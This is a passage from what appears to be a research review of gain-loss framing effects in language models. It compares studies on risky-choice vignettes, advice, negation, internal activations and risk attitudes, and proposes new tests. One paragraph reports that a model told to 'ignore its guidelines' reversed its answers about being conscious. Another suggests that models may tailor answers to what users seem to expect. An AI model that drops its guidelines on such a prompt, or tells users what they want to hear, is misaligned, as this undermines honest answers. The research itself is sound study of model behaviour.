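| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 24% |

All six models took the sure option less often in the loss frame, as people do. Each showed a gap of at least 23 points whichever topics appeared as gains, so the choice of topics can't explain the result. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they chose without first writing out any reasoning.

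The last column, calculated from the published percentages, compares the gap with the variation between repeated answers. If a model takes the sure option with probability *p* on a given prompt, two of its answers to that prompt will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For GPT-4.1 this is zero in the gain frame, where it always took the sure option, and at most 47% in the loss frame, so the average is at most 24%. Its answers to opposite wordings of the same scenario must differ at least 62% of the time, which is the size of the gap. The wording therefore made more difference than random variation in every model, though only narrowly for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

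Most of these gaps are larger than the 22 points found in the closest replications with people, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure compares many people who each answered once, while the model figure compares many answers from one system. GPT-4.1 is more like one person who usually changes their answer when the wording changes. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, only about a fifth of the people who saw both versions changed their answer.

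The size of the gap also depends on the exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original scenarios twice without changing the numbers or the frame, and the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. Testing a model on a single vignette can therefore give a misleading figure, even after hundreds of repetitions.

### Giving advice

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested the advice models give, using 2,880 prompts based on 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one scenario, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup and asks what to do. The gain frame gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss frame gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model must answer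 "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The task is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem, because the model judges a single course of action.

Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes (98.1%) were into or out of "uncertain", and models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" in the gain frame to "no" in the loss frame, and 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain". So the advice was less favourable in the loss frame in at least 92% of the changes. People also rate a treatment lower when they hear about deaths instead of survival.

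A small change in a model's assessment can move its answer into a different category if the assessment was already close to the line between "uncertain" and "no". The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5, and their ratings were only 0.29 points higher on average in the loss frame. The difference was largest when the chance of success was 20% (0.54 points) and smallest when it was 80% (0.11 points).

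Zhang and colleagues also measured how much repeated answers varied. They rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and gave each prompt three times to three of the models. Two answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for two answers to opposite frames. The 7.1% is low partly because they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. At that setting, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Chandramouli and Gernand set it to 1.0, so their models' answers could vary more. The framing effect exceeded the variation between repeats at both settings.

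### When the effect is missing or reversed

Other experiments show that the usual framing effect can reverse. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can run, the disease problem and an invented equivalent about a logistics failure. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model chose the sure option nearly every time in both frames, and the gap between frames was about 2 points. When the prompt named the framing experiment, the gap was 62 points for the disease problem and 79 for the invented one. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect, to −32 and −46 points. Each figure is based on about 160 answers per frame, but Bose tested only one scenario of each kind and one model.

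The prompts in the six-model experiment fell between these two conditions. They told the model it was a participant in a decision-making study but did not mention framing.

A model that always takes the sure option can still be sensitive to the frame, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) illustrates with a decision model called Jev.

In an edited version of a framing task, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 answers, under both the gain and loss frames. But Jev also returns a probability for each option, and *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports that the loss frame lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points on average. This shift is the opposite of the usual framing effect, and it doesn't show up in a count of choices.

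Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, also found a reversal. Seven models answered short problems about managerial decisions on a numbered scale, and on the framing problems all seven leaned in the opposite direction from the one expected of people. However, there were only five framing problems, and every model got the same ones, so the models' agreement may come from something peculiar to those problems.

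### Supplying the other half of the description

DeKay found that a gap of about 10 points remains in people when both options have complete descriptions. Two of the experiments with models also supplied the missing half of the descriptions, but neither matches DeKay's test exactly.

Chandramouli and Gernand let the models open some of seven information cards before choosing. Each card had one line about each option, on matters such as cost, timing and side effects. The benefits card described what an option would keep or save, and the worst-case card what it would lose or fail to save. A model that opened both therefore read about the outcomes as both gains and losses, while the options themselves kept their original wording. The table gives the gap between the frames in percentage points.

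| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but it did not shrink steadily as cards were added. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell to 36 points and then rose above its starting level, and Qwen3's grew again after two cards. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand had set a standard that the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap must lie within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met it.

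The gaps could have shrunk without the models becoming less sensitive to the wording. Most of the cards gave extra reasons against the gamble, such as a two-week delay or unknown side effects. Without cards, the models already took the sure option 83% to 100% of the time in the gain frame, so these reasons could raise that figure much more in the loss frame, which alone would shrink the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge this problem. They also note that the models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, that each model picked its own cards, and that all four scenarios have the same structure.

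Even so, reading both halves of a description did not remove the effect in every model in the experiment. When they could open four cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini each opened both the benefits card and the worst-case card in at least about 80% of runs, but the gap was 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 66 points for GPT-4o-mini.

Most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario in the loss frame, where the sure option is worded as 400 people dying. Without that scenario, their gaps with cards were between 0 and 3 points. The two outbreak versions are also less clearly equivalent than the other pairs. In the introduction, the outbreak will "affect" 600 people rather than kill them, so in the gain frame the people the programme doesn't save might still survive.

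Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students. When the students opened at most one card, they took the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, the rates did not clearly differ. This comparison cannot show that information reduces framing effects in people, because the students chose how many cards to open, always saw the gain scenarios first and never saw the same topic in both frames.

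When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in the prompt, the share of recommendations that changed with the frame fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, which is about the rate at which repeated answers to a single prompt differed. This happened because their procedure turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, which gives a 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not. With identical prompts, the answers can differ only because of variation between repeats.

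This is a useful remedy, because a system that gives advice could convert a user's wording before answering. It translates every description into a standard form, which Tversky and Kahneman thought people fail to do for themselves. But it does not test whether the frame would still affect a model's answers when the description is complete. DeKay's complete descriptions still used "saved" in one frame and "die" in the other.

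Zhang and colleagues' other remedy, which is closer to the tests with people, kept the original wording but told the model to identify both probabilities and base its advice on them, not on whether the prompt used positive or negative terms. Recommendations still changed in 22.8% of cases. Chick, Reyna and Corbin similarly found framing effects in people they had taught to fill in the missing outcomes.

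### Reasoning models and conversational models

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, while conversational models usually answer straight away. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on three choices between risky options and found that the models fell into these two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly picked the option with the higher average payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it much less reliably. Ge and colleagues also concluded that the conversational models were highly sensitive to gain-loss framing and the reasoning models were not.

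The gain and loss versions in this experiment describe different outcomes. In one problem, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. Because the outcomes differ, a change of choice between the versions does not violate description invariance. The experiment resembles tests of the reflection effect, which is people's tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

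Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency takes the reversal of payoffs into account:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*g* − (1 − *l*)|

Here *g* is the share of answers that pick a given option when it involves winning, and *l* is the share that pick the same option when it involves losing. The score is highest when a respondent picks an option in one version as often as they reject it in the other. In the problem about 5,000 and 3,500, four simple ways of choosing would get these scores:

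| Way of choosing | Gambles to win | Gambles to avoid a loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better average payoff | Always | Never | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | Never | Always | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | Half the time | Half the time | 1 |
| Always gambles | Always | Always | 0 |

A perfect score could therefore come from someone who calculates averages, shows the full reversal that prospect theory describes, or answers at random. A low score means the respondent tended to pick the same option whether it involved winning or losing. This may explain why the 360 people in Ge and colleagues' experiment seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models did, a result that surprised the researchers.

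The finding about average payoffs is sound, but it has little bearing on the disease problem. One option had the better average in all three of Ge and colleagues' problems, whereas the two programmes in the disease problem have the same average. A model that compares averages would still need some other basis for choosing between them, and the wording could influence that choice.

Reasoning models changed their recommendations when Zhang and colleagues kept the probabilities the same and changed only the wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues had placed among the insensitive models, did so in 32.6% of cases, and GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, in 33.4%. Of the seven models, only GPT-4o-mini changed more often than these two, at 63.3%, and Qwen3-VL-235B changed least often, at 21.6%.

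Reasoning may still make a difference despite these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 14.1% in the test with conversational prompts, which did not include GPT-5. The prompts also leave out how good a success or how bad a failure would be, so a model can't calculate the best answer. Reasoning models might resist the frame when there is something to calculate and follow it when there isn't, which would reconcile the two studies. To test this, researchers would have to vary the wording and the difference in average payoff separately in the same models.

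Kraishan compared reasoning models with close relatives that answer directly, and compared GPT-5.1 with its reasoning on and off. Across framing and five other biases, reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of irrelevant features of the prompt. The reasoning models were slightly more influenced, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because this result combines all six biases, it doesn't show whether reasoning reduces framing effects in particular. Kraishan cites work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were more resistant to framing than other models but had no similar advantage on other biases.

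Models can also respond strongly to other changes in wording. In a larger study, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote by all living people. Anyone who picks option A survives, and anyone who picks option B dies unless enough others pick it too. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the prompt emphasised the individual's own survival, and in 68.8% when it stated that everyone would survive if most people picked B. Only the second prompt includes an explicit statement that everyone can survive, and the study does not compare gain wording with loss wording. In an exploratory analysis, the shift was 76 percentage points among answers without visible reasoning and 25 among answers with it, but Wang and Zhang did not design the study to isolate the effect of reasoning.

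None of these studies tested a flagship model released since the middle of 2026. Chandramouli and Gernand used one, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but only to write their paraphrases. The large gaps between a sure option and a gamble come from older models that answered directly, and no comparable experiment has yet shown whether the newest models show them too.

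## What could explain the effect in language models

A language model can reach the same answers as people in a different way. In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect on the disease problem only when the prompt named the framing experiment. The effect looks like the human one, but the model may have been repeating accounts of the experiment from its training data, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students could not have been repeating anything they had read about it.

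At least four things could make a model's answers depend on wording, and more than one may apply to the same model.

The model may form something like a gist, such as "some are saved", and apply stable values to it. If so, the usual effect should appear even in problems unlike any in its training text, as long as the options have the same gist. The effect should also reverse when the goal is reversed, as with the farmer who wants the locusts dead.

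The model may instead copy patterns from human writing. Psychology textbooks describe the disease problem and the usual answers to it, and in ordinary stories people who are losing often take desperate risks. If this is the cause, the effect should weaken when the same choice is presented with unfamiliar words, symbols or situations.

A third possibility is that the model mishandles words such as "not" and "no one". This would make its answers depend on wording but would not produce the usual framing effect. If a model overlooked the "no" in the gamble, it would read the gain frame as a gamble that saves 600 people either way, which is better than saving 200. It would read the loss frame as a gamble that kills 600 people either way, which is worse than 400 deaths. It should therefore gamble in the gain frame and take the sure option in the loss frame, the reverse of what most people do.

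Finally, developers train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model may use the wording as a clue to the answer its user expects. If so, changing the instructions should affect its answers more than changing how the options are described.

### Stories and symbols

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether models still respond to gains and losses when a problem has no story. Five models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, first chose among three options in seven worded scenarios. The options were half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, so each was worth half a point on average. Each model answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often the models took either of the risky options.

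| Scenario | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 11% | 92% |
| Border dispute | 32% | 75% |
| Border dispute, in French | 60% | 75% |
| Maritime crisis | 45% | 76% |
| Trade route | 18% | 12% |
| Business merger | 38% | 34% |
| Career change | 57% | 12% |

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in symbols. The prompt gave a starting value, which was zero in the gain frame and negative in the loss frame, and the probabilities of the three possible changes. The two models rated the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. When Payne required them to pick one, they chose the guaranteed half point in all 399 usable answers, in both frames. Payne concludes that the framing effect is embedded in language.

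The comparison is less clean than it looks because the symbolic prompt defined the value of a change as its size and asked for the option with the highest expected value, which made "equally good" the correct answer. The forced choice is more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't determine how to break a tie. But even in the loss frame, each option offered an improvement or no change. The gist explanation therefore predicts a preference for the certain half point in both frames, because it guarantees something while the other option might give nothing. A rule of avoiding risk when expected values are equal would lead to the same choice, and o3 stated such a rule in one of its answers.

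The worded versions also differ in more than wording. The championship game is tied in the gain frame, but in the loss frame the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so half a point is of little use. The loss version of the career scenario describes widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job. Many of the differences in the table may be sensible responses to different situations.

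Still, the results count against two simple explanations. If the models had only learnt from textbooks that people gamble when they are losing, they should have taken more risks in the career scenario's loss frame, but they took far fewer. A contrast between something and nothing can't explain the military results, because the loss frames there described every option as territory secured or not secured. The preference for risk must have come from the rest of the story. A gist could include that story ("we are losing our land"), but that is a broader idea of gist than the one in the formal version of fuzzy-trace theory.

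Working out the averages didn't remove the effect. By Payne's account, o3 worked them out in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios, yet it took significantly more risk in the loss frames of the maritime crisis and the English border dispute. This is understandable, since the averages were equal and didn't favor one option over another.

### Overlooking "not"

Two audits that tested models on moral dilemmas provide the main evidence on negation. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with a proposal in each of 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and could easily rob a store. Some prompts proposed that he should rob it and others that he should not. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not"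 as support for the action.

| Models | Support when asked about "should" | Support when asked about "should not" | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 77% | −0.54 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | −0.08 |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | +0.16 |

The signed score adds the rates of agreement with the two proposals and subtracts 1. It is zero if a model agrees with one proposal as often as it disagrees with the other, negative if the model rejects both, and positive if it accepts both. The small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, which Elkins and Chun interpret as blindness to the word "not".

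Some dilemmas don't fit that interpretation. The small models agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store. If they had ignored "not", they should also have agreed about half the time that he should not rob it, but they never did. In another dilemma, a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models supported firing every time under both wordings. On the audit's usual scoring, this means they agreed that he should fire and disagreed that he should not, as a model that understood "not" would do. The similar averages may therefore come from several habits, such as answering "disagree" to anything that contains a negative word.

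The size of the problem is also uncertain. Two trained annotators coded 198 responses, with negated prompts oversampled. The simple count treated 102 of these responses as support for the action, but 39 of the 102 did not support it, and in 25 of those 39 the model opposed it. In 13% of the whole sample, the reasons given contradicted the decision.

A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covers 23 models and 39,975 decisions. Support for the action rose from 29% with "should" to 80% with "should not" among small open-weight models, and from 25% to 40% among US commercial models. These figures agree with the other audit, but they aren't independent confirmation, because both audits come from the same researchers and use the same kinds of prompt and many of the same models. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that people and models may show similar patterns for very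 different reasons, and that behavioural data cannot determine whether they do.

Faulty negation is a poor explanation of the usual gain-loss effect. Misreading negation would reverse the effect with the standard wording, and the problem is worst in small models, whereas large commercial models such as GPT-4.1 have shown big effects in the usual direction. Faulty negation could still contribute to some of the reversed effects. It should matter most for descriptions such as "400 people will not be saved", because a model that missed the "not" would tend to choose that option.

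### Measurements inside the models

If researchers can't identify the mechanism from a model's behaviour, they can look at what happens inside the model as it chooses. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with FRAGILE, a collection of 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reworded each decision to favour the option a model had originally rejected, while trying to keep the facts the same. Some versions told the story from the standpoint of a particular value, some presented one option's results as immediate and the other's as distant, and some described an option more vividly, but none compared gains with losses.

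They also paraphrased the problems without any slant, to see how often a model changed its decision anyway. The table gives the range of averages across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Kind of rewording | Decisions that changed | Changed by paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Time | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Vividness | 9–17% | 11–19% |

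Wording about values and time changed decisions more than paraphrasing alone did, but vivid wording did not. Paraphrasing alone still changed many decisions.

Hwang and colleagues examined the models with the logit lens. A model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The logit lens translates the numbers at one layer into the words that the model would be most likely to produce if processing stopped there. Cases in which the decision changed differed from the others mainly in the middle to final layers. When the rewording concerned time, the translation produced words such as "immediate" and "instantly" in one model. When it concerned values, the translation produced mostly fragments that are hard to interpret.

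These measurements show what information is present when the model chooses, but not how the model uses it. The instructions for writing the short-term versions suggested words such as "immediately" and "right now", so the model may just have been carrying over words from the prompt. We would also expect cases with different answers to separate in the later layers whatever the cause, because those layers lead directly to the answer.

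Hwang and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering the numbers inside the model. Their method adds a direction taken from the model's response to a question about its own values, removes the directions associated with time and vividness, and includes an instruction to rely on its core values. It reduced the share of decisions that changed from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. In Llama, leaving out the removal step raised the share for wording about time from 13.3% to 45.6%, so the removed directions probably influence the choice. This doesn't establish that Llama has stable values, because an alteration that made a model stick to one answer regardless of the facts would also reduce changed decisions.

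Researchers could test the gist explanation by finding an internal pattern that "200 saved" and "350 saved" share and "none saved" lacks, then altering that pattern while leaving the exact numbers in place. If the model's choice changed with the pattern, that would be good evidence that it chooses by something like a gist.

### Copying and compliance in self-reports

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) provides the best evidence about where a model's wording comes from, though its subject is what models say when asked whether they are conscious, not framing. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of ordinary text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller collection of example conversations. Šekrst used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of models whose developers released versions from many stages of training, and counted phrases in the models' training text or in close substitutes for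 it.

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the ordinary text used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used for fine-tuning. OLMo 2 rarely spoke as an AI before fine-tuning, although Šekrst had expected it to pick up the phrase from chatbot transcripts on the web. The share of its responses in which it did so rose from 1.8% to 31.1% after the first round of fine-tuning. This is a clear case of a model copying wording from a particular source that researchers traced.

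The same models also complied with their prompts. When asked directly, the final version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 59% of its answers. When the prompt first told it that it had no inner life, that rate rose to 92%. Removing the hidden markers that set up a conversation lowered the 92% to 49%, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning. In a separate test with a chat prompt, the model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25.

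These results make copying and compliance more plausible as causes of framing effects, but the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and none of the questions involved risk. Šekrst's method would also work for risky choices. If a model favours the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame before fine-tuning, ordinary text is enough to produce the effect. If the effect appears only after fine-tuning, the example conversations or people's ratings are more likely causes.

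### Risk attitudes across tasks

A framing effect could also be a departure from a model's general attitude to risk, if it has one. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. The researchers could then compare how much risk different participants took when they rated the danger the same.

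Most models were consistent within a task. At similar levels of perceived danger, a model's most common category accounted for between 80% (Grok 4) and nearly 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of its decisions on average. The six models ranked in the same order of caution in the medical and investment tasks. The drone task matched this order only after Sun and colleagues left out Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Excluding a model after seeing its results weakens this evidence, but the other five would be very unlikely to rank in the same order in all three tasks by chance.

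The danger ratings in the drone task have a weakness, because participants gave them only after the flight. A reckless flight with several collisions might make the same conditions seem more dangerous. The models also covered a much narrower range of risk attitudes than the 100 people did, so small differences were enough to determine their order.

This is reasonable evidence that some models tend towards caution or risk across tasks. It doesn't show whether that tendency is format-bound, because Sun and colleagues did not vary gain and loss wording. A model could be the most cautious of the six in every task and still take more risks whenever a prompt mentions losses.

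### The conditions for an attitude

In language models, researchers have tested some of the four conditions for an attitude (stability, transfer, influence on action, and interaction with other beliefs and goals) much more than others.

Stability has received the most attention, but it is weaker evidence of an attitude in a model than in a person. If nobody changes a model's parameters or settings, it should answer the same prompt with the same probabilities next year. Consistency across paraphrases is more informative, though results are mixed. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the gap between frames kept its usual direction across paraphrases, but its size varied greatly in some models. A format-bound attitude should persist when the wording changes but the format doesn't, so the largest of these variations are evidence against one.

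There is some evidence of transfer. The six models in that experiment showed the usual effect whichever topics were presented as gains, and Sun and colleagues found a general risk tendency across quite different tasks. But in Payne's results, the effect reversed when the subject was a career. No study has yet checked whether transfer depends on subject matter, for example whether a preference for saving people carries over to new emergencies but not to problems about pests.

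There is little evidence about action. The drone task involved a series of moves with simulated consequences, which is closer to action than a single answer, but it had no gain and loss versions. The framing studies recorded choices, ratings or advice. The contradictions between reasons and decisions in the moral dilemmas are good grounds for not inferring what a model will do from what it says about its values.

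Interaction with goals is the most useful condition for separating an attitude from a copied phrase, and no one seems to have tested it properly. Models change their answers when a prompt gives them a different character or tells them something about themselves, but they could do this by complying with whatever the prompt suggests, which does not require a goal of their own. The locust problem would be a better test, because the prompt would state the goal without hinting at which option serves it.

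### The missing experiment

DeKay's 18 pairs of descriptions, which vary whether each option mentions its good aspect, its bad aspect or both, would separate several of these explanations. No published test of all 18 pairs on language models has come to light, nor one that deletes the gamble's zero or nonzero part. The explanations make different predictions for the two deletions:

| Explanation | Standard wording | Zero part removed | Nonzero part removed |
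|---|---|---|---|
| Stable values applied to a gist | Usual effect | No effect | Larger effect |
| Copying the textbook answer | Usual effect | Same effect | Same effect |
| Copying a preference for what sounds good | Usual effect | No effect | Larger effect |
| Overlooking "no" | Reversed effect | No effect | Gamble in both frames |
| Compliance | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions |

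A model that has learnt to answer "saved" with the sure option and "die" with the gamble should do so whichever part of the gamble is left out. If the effect disappears when the zero part is left out, the model is not just repeating the textbook answer.

When the nonzero part of the gamble is removed, a model that overlooks "no" should gamble in both frames, provided it assumes that all 600 people are involved. The gain frame then offers a two-thirds probability that no one will be saved. Without the "no", this becomes a two-thirds chance of saving 600 people, or 400 on average, which is better than saving 200 for certain. The loss frame becomes a one-third chance that 600 people die, or 200 deaths on average, which is better than 400 certain deaths. People in DeKay's experiment, by contrast, rarely gambled in the gain frame.

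The deletions can't separate a gist from a learnt preference for whatever sounds good, because both predict the same results. A version of the problem about locusts could separate them. A model that applies a stable goal to the gist should show the reverse of the usual effect, whereas one that responds only to how pleasant the words are should still show the usual effect. Researchers could also replace "saved" with an invented verb and define it in the prompt. The effect should persist if it comes from a gist, but disappear if it depends on the familiar word.

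The scenarios would have to be new, because the published ones may be in the models' training data. New scenarios might still not be enough, since the training data could also include the deletion results, and a model could apply them to a new story. To check for this, researchers could present each problem once as a routine task and once as a psychology experiment. If the expected pattern appears only when the problem is presented as an experiment, the model is probably reproducing findings about people from its training data.

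Researchers should also write down their predictions before collecting any answers. DeKay's model of milder negations, with *f* fixed at the human estimate, would predict the relative sizes of the effects. Researchers should record the probability the tested model gives to each option, because counting choices hid the shift in the decision model Jev. They should use many scenarios with a few repetitions each, rather than one scenario repeated a thousand times.

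Each of DeKay's participants saw only one of the 18 pairs, but a model can answer all 18 in separate conversations. The results would show how a single system responds to the whole set, though not how individual people treat negations.
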